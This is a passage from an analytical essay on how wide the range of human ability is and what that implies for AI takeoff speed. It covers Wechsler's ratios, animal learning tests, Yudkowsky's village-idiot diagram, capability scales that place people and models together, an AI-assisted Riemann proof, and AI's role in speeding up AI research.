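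Broader measurements of human ability give a much narrower range. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed the intelligence tests that bear his name, collected about ninety sets of measurements of human bodies and abilities. For each he took the second-lowest and second-highest of every thousand people and divided the larger value by the smaller. Stephenson (1936), in *The Range of Human Capacities*, a review of Wechsler's book, lists some of the ratios:

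| Measurement | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

If people near the extremes usually differ only two- or threefold, Yudkowsky's thin band looks more plausible. But small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. If success at some job depended on the product of three abilities, someone 2.5 times as good as a colleague at each would achieve almost sixteen times as much. This may reconcile Wechsler's numbers with those collected by AI Impacts, which cites William Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while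 someone scored 100.

Stephenson accepted Wechsler's ratios for physical traits but doubted them for mental ones. University College London gave an intelligence test to about 400 applicants a year, and he put the lowest and highest scores at 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. A longer test with more questions would have raised the ratio, because the slowest applicants rarely finished a question in time and the quickest never tired. He wrote that the ratio depended entirely on what one takes as the "units of amount".

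The IQ ratio of 2.30, from scores of 161 and 70, has a related weakness because it depends on where the scale puts zero. Adding 100 points to everybody's score would lower the ratio to 1.54 without any change in the people. Wechsler's figures also don't separate talent from training. *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a post from psychologist Eric Turkheimer's Genetics and Human Agency project, notes that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean what people can do now, regardless of what they might be able to learn.

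### Animals and people on the same test

Wechsler measured only people, so his ratios can't be used to compare the human range with the distance down to other animals. That comparison requires giving people and animals the same test. One candidate is the oddity problem, in which the subject sees several objects and finds food under the one that differs from the rest. In a comparison from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138.

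The children needed 622 more trials than the best humans, and the monkeys needed 710 more than the children, so the human range is nearly as wide as the gap below it. The human range is far wider when measured by ratios, because the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the monkeys needed only 1.9 times as many as the children. Both comparisons are closer to Theory 1.1 than to Yudkowsky's diagram. But the lowest human scores here come from small children, who will improve as they grow up, whereas the village idiot in the diagram is supposed to be an adult.

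Trial counts also vary a lot between experiments. *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983) reports that Irwin Bernstein's 1961 study used a harder version, in which the objects that belong together are similar but not identical. His apes learned it in 530 to 640 trials and his monkeys in 940 to 2,060. Those apes were quicker than the children in the other comparison, but that doesn't prove apes are cleverer than children.

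Differences in eyesight also distort comparisons between species. Thomas (2019), in *Oddity*, describes a related task in which an animal tries one of two new objects and should know from the result which to pick next time. The psychologist J. M. Warren first proposed the task as a way to compare learning ability across species, then decided it was a better test of vision. Rats working by sight chose correctly on the second try only 55% of the time after a thousand problems, while a chimpanzee reached about 95% within 150. Bailey and Thomas later gave four rats oddity problems with scented ping-pong balls. By problems 16 to 30, the rats chose correctly on the second try 87% of the time, which Thomas says compares favorably with the chimpanzee.

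## What does the width of the range imply for takeoff speed, and what have language models shown?

If Einstein is as far above the average person as Theory 1.1 puts him, an AI that improves at a steady pace will need a long time to reach him. Alexander called this the good news. He expected AI to cross the human range slowly in "common sense", "scientific planning" and "political acumen", as it had in chess. The bad news was that evolution had covered the same distance very quickly. He suggested that intelligence might be easy to scale up past a certain level, so that developers could get more of it just by adding more inputs. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

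The good news depends on AI continuing to improve at a steady pace, which the bad news gives reason to doubt. Alexander admitted that AI did not behave like a hydrogen bomb in 2017, when building a better chess engine or self-driving car still took a lot of work. But he thought it might later, after reaching some critical mass.

Alexander had already argued that intelligence is easy to scale when he thought the human range was narrow. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagined a scale of animal intelligence with nematodes at 1, cows at 90, chimps at 99 and modern humans at 100. He suggested that once developers reached cow level, they might reach human intelligence by setting the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and superintelligence by adding another zero.

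Both versions rely on how little time evolution needed, which is weaker evidence than it looks. By Alexander's count, it took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only a few tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. But human brains changed little in that second period, when people advanced mostly by accumulating knowledge rather than adding neurons.

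### What a bigger brain might buy

Grace expected general AI to cross the human range slowly, and saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one. But she also gave reasons for doubt. Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms or more training data might drive progress in general AI. It was also possible that human ways of thinking benefit much more from extra hardware than chess programs do. According to Grace, chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware. She derived her much higher figure for brains, about 300 points per doubling in size, as follows:

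- The standard deviation of brain size, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average, is about 10% of the average. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is therefore about seven standard deviations.
- Given the correlation of one third between brain size and intelligence, seven standard deviations of size predict about two of intelligence.
- One standard deviation of chess performance is about 2,000/7, or roughly 300 Elo points.
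- If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess performance, two standard deviations of intelligence are worth about one of chess, or 300 points.

The book *Genius in Chess* gives the same figure, though Grace calls it unjustified.

At 30 to 60 points per doubling, the 2,102-point climb from beginner level to above Kasparov takes 35 to 70 doublings, but at 300 points it takes only seven. If hardware doubled every two years and nothing else improved, the climb would take 70 to 140 years at the lower rates and 14 years at the higher one.

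Grace's calculation is fragile, though, because it takes a correlation among living people, almost all of whom are within three standard deviations of the average, and extends it to seven. The correlation also doesn't prove that extra size causes the extra intelligence. And the estimate would apply only to AI that benefits from hardware the way a brain does, and Grace left open whether AI does.

### Yudkowsky's concession

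In 2025 someone wrote on the social network X that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the "tiny gap" chart was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he pointed out that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on this subject.

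Five years is very short compared with the half century that chess took, but it is only the time elapsed so far, since Yudkowsky didn't think AI had reached Einstein's level. It was also longer than many of his readers had expected. In the LessWrong discussion of his remarks, one person who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had understood him to predict that AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months.

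Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considered the village idiot claim the most obvious example of how wrong Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been about AI. As far as he knew, they had never publicly reckoned with it. This confused Adam Scholl, who took the 2008 essay to be about how much room there is above humans. AI's progress toward Einstein's level is little evidence of that. Shlegeris agreed and called his own reading sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back, because the concession really was about how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. So Shlegeris was right about what Yudkowsky had expected, even though Scholl had read the essay correctly.

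### Whether training on human text explains the delay

Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thought the crossing might be slow because of how developers build language models. A model learns by predicting text that people wrote. The internet has plenty of text by ordinary people, so a single training run can take a model from random numbers to roughly ordinary ability within months. Text that would teach it to think like a genius is much harder to collect, and further progress depends on researchers finding one improvement after another. If so, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein could still be small, and a different kind of AI might cross it quickly.

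Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris, disputed that progress had slowed. He pointed to time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take a person. Time horizons had risen smoothly while developers were rapidly scaling up training on text, and if anything had risen faster afterwards. Ruthenis replied that this was the wrong measure, because his own claim compared how fast a model learns within one training run with how fast models improve from one to the next. That answers Greenblatt's objection, but it also means that we can't use the record of released models to test Ruthenis's theory.

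Chess is evidence against imitation as a general explanation, because the programs that took half a century to cross the human range relied mainly on searching through moves and did not learn by copying human games. Imitation might still explain what happened with language models, but then the similarity to chess would be a coincidence.

One participant proposed instead that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with an enormous amount of knowledge. People seem to learn more from each example, and a person will improve much more than an AI from a thousand games of chess. Another participant replied that developers have had little reason to make AIs learn from fewer games, since an AI can play against itself almost for free. Game-playing networks are also about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are perhaps ten to a hundred times smaller than human brains. Larger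 networks learn more from the same data, so size may explain some of the apparent difference in intelligence.

Another objector argued that takeoff had not begun. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had debated takeoff with Yudkowsky, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. The objector saw no effect of AI on world output, and concluded that nobody had yet had much chance to observe whether takeoff would be slow. Christiano had expected very powerful AI to transform the economy years before incredibly powerful AI arrived. If takeoff started soon, in a world that AI had hardly changed, it would therefore look more like what he calls fast. This could happen even if AI crosses the range of human ability slowly.

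### People and models on one scale

The 2025 discussion had no agreed measure of how models compared with people. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to supply one by placing human tiers, or groups of test-takers, on the same scale as AI models. It extended a method by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. The method uses the pattern of scores to estimate each model's capability and the difficulty of each benchmark, or standard test, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The lab collected published human scores and treated each tier as another model.

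| Human tier | Capability score | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Nearly level in early 2026 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027, by forecast |

By these figures, AI will take about five years to go from the level of average humans to that of top performers, with domain experts exactly halfway up the scale. The forecast extends the recent trend in a straight line, with a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028.

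That interval is much too narrow to reflect the weakness of the human data. Most tiers have only two to four scores. On a hard mathematics benchmark, one computer science student, who scored 40%, represents the skilled generalists, and one three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90%, represents the top performers. Both took questions from every level of the test, but the lab used their scores for its hardest level, which probably overstates how well they would do on it. The only other score for top performers in the lab's list comes from a leading player at a geography benchmark, so the date for the end of the crossing depends on two people.

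A reader objected that average humans, generalists and experts were all still employable, so models couldn't have passed them in any ordinary sense. The lab replied that its results apply only to closed-ended technical and scientific questions. It said real experts had answered these questions under time limits and scored lower than the leading models.

A deeper problem with the single scale is that people and models find different things hard. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, average humans ranked above domain experts. It got the expected order by dropping eight of the benchmarks.

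In a later version, from the end of August 2026, the lab replaced the single scale with four skills. Each person or model has an ability in every skill, and each benchmark gives every skill a weight. The expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

The a's are the test-taker's abilities, the w's are the benchmark's weights, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing at random. S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the weighted abilities add up to the difficulty. On a four-option exam g is 0.25, so a test-taker at the midpoint of the curve should score 62.5%. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

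| Skill | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human tier | Already passed |
| Agentic work, meaning long tasks that take many steps | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence, mostly abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
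| Older question-answering tests | Below the human tiers, but nobody has run them on the newest models | None |

On one chemistry benchmark, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, and every model since 2023 is above the human tiers in science. These results are less impressive than they look. The lab thinks the benchmarks mainly reward broad recall rather than the ability to do science.

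The dates are also uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per test-taker, and the lab's repeated runs at first produced different sets of skills. To get consistent results, the lab required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every skill and assumed that new models usually improve on earlier ones in the same family.

Even so, four of the final ten runs placed the human tiers differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those four, models will soon have passed every tier in agentic work but are still below average humans on abstract puzzles. It is therefore unclear from the data whether AI has reached the average human at puzzles, let alone how long it will take to reach the best humans.

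### The Riemann hypothesis

In the 2015 Slate Star Codex post, Alexander gave an example of a hard takeoff. A toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis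 and running it through several independent checkers.

A month before the proof, Claude was already far above the level of a cow. On the lab's single scale, the best models had passed average humans four years before the proof. But progress was rapid near the end. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, though it had found a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof came about three months later.

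Alpöge's contribution makes it harder to say which human level the AI had passed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. A mathematician and an AI together did what no mathematician had managed alone in 167 years, but that doesn't show when an AI working alone passed the best mathematicians.

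Alexander's example also combined a great proof with a general ability to get things done, but in 2026 models achieved the first without the second. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had given six models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could "not yet" automate the organization. But the newsletter also reported that, within six months, the best models had gone from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Without a comparison with the best human players, this isn't a measured crossing of the human range, though chess programs never improved nearly that fast.

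### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Straight-line forecasts assume that AI will not change the pace of AI research. That assumption could fail before AI reaches the top of the human range, because a model only needs to match a competent AI researcher to start doing the work that improves AI. Slow progress up to that level would then be a poor basis for predicting how long the rest of the range will take. In September 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith described belief in such a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, in his introduction to a skeptical guest essay, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

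Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the research, with humans still involved. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, attributed recent advances in its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

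Both accounts could be true, because the work people still do limits how much automation speeds up a project. Suppose AI does a tenth of the work instantly and the rest takes people as long as before. The project then runs only 11% faster, even if the automated tenth produced some of the most important improvements. If AI does half the work instantly, the project runs twice as fast, and at nine tenths it runs ten times as fast. A lab could therefore speed up only a little for years and then a great deal as AI takes over the last tasks that still need people.
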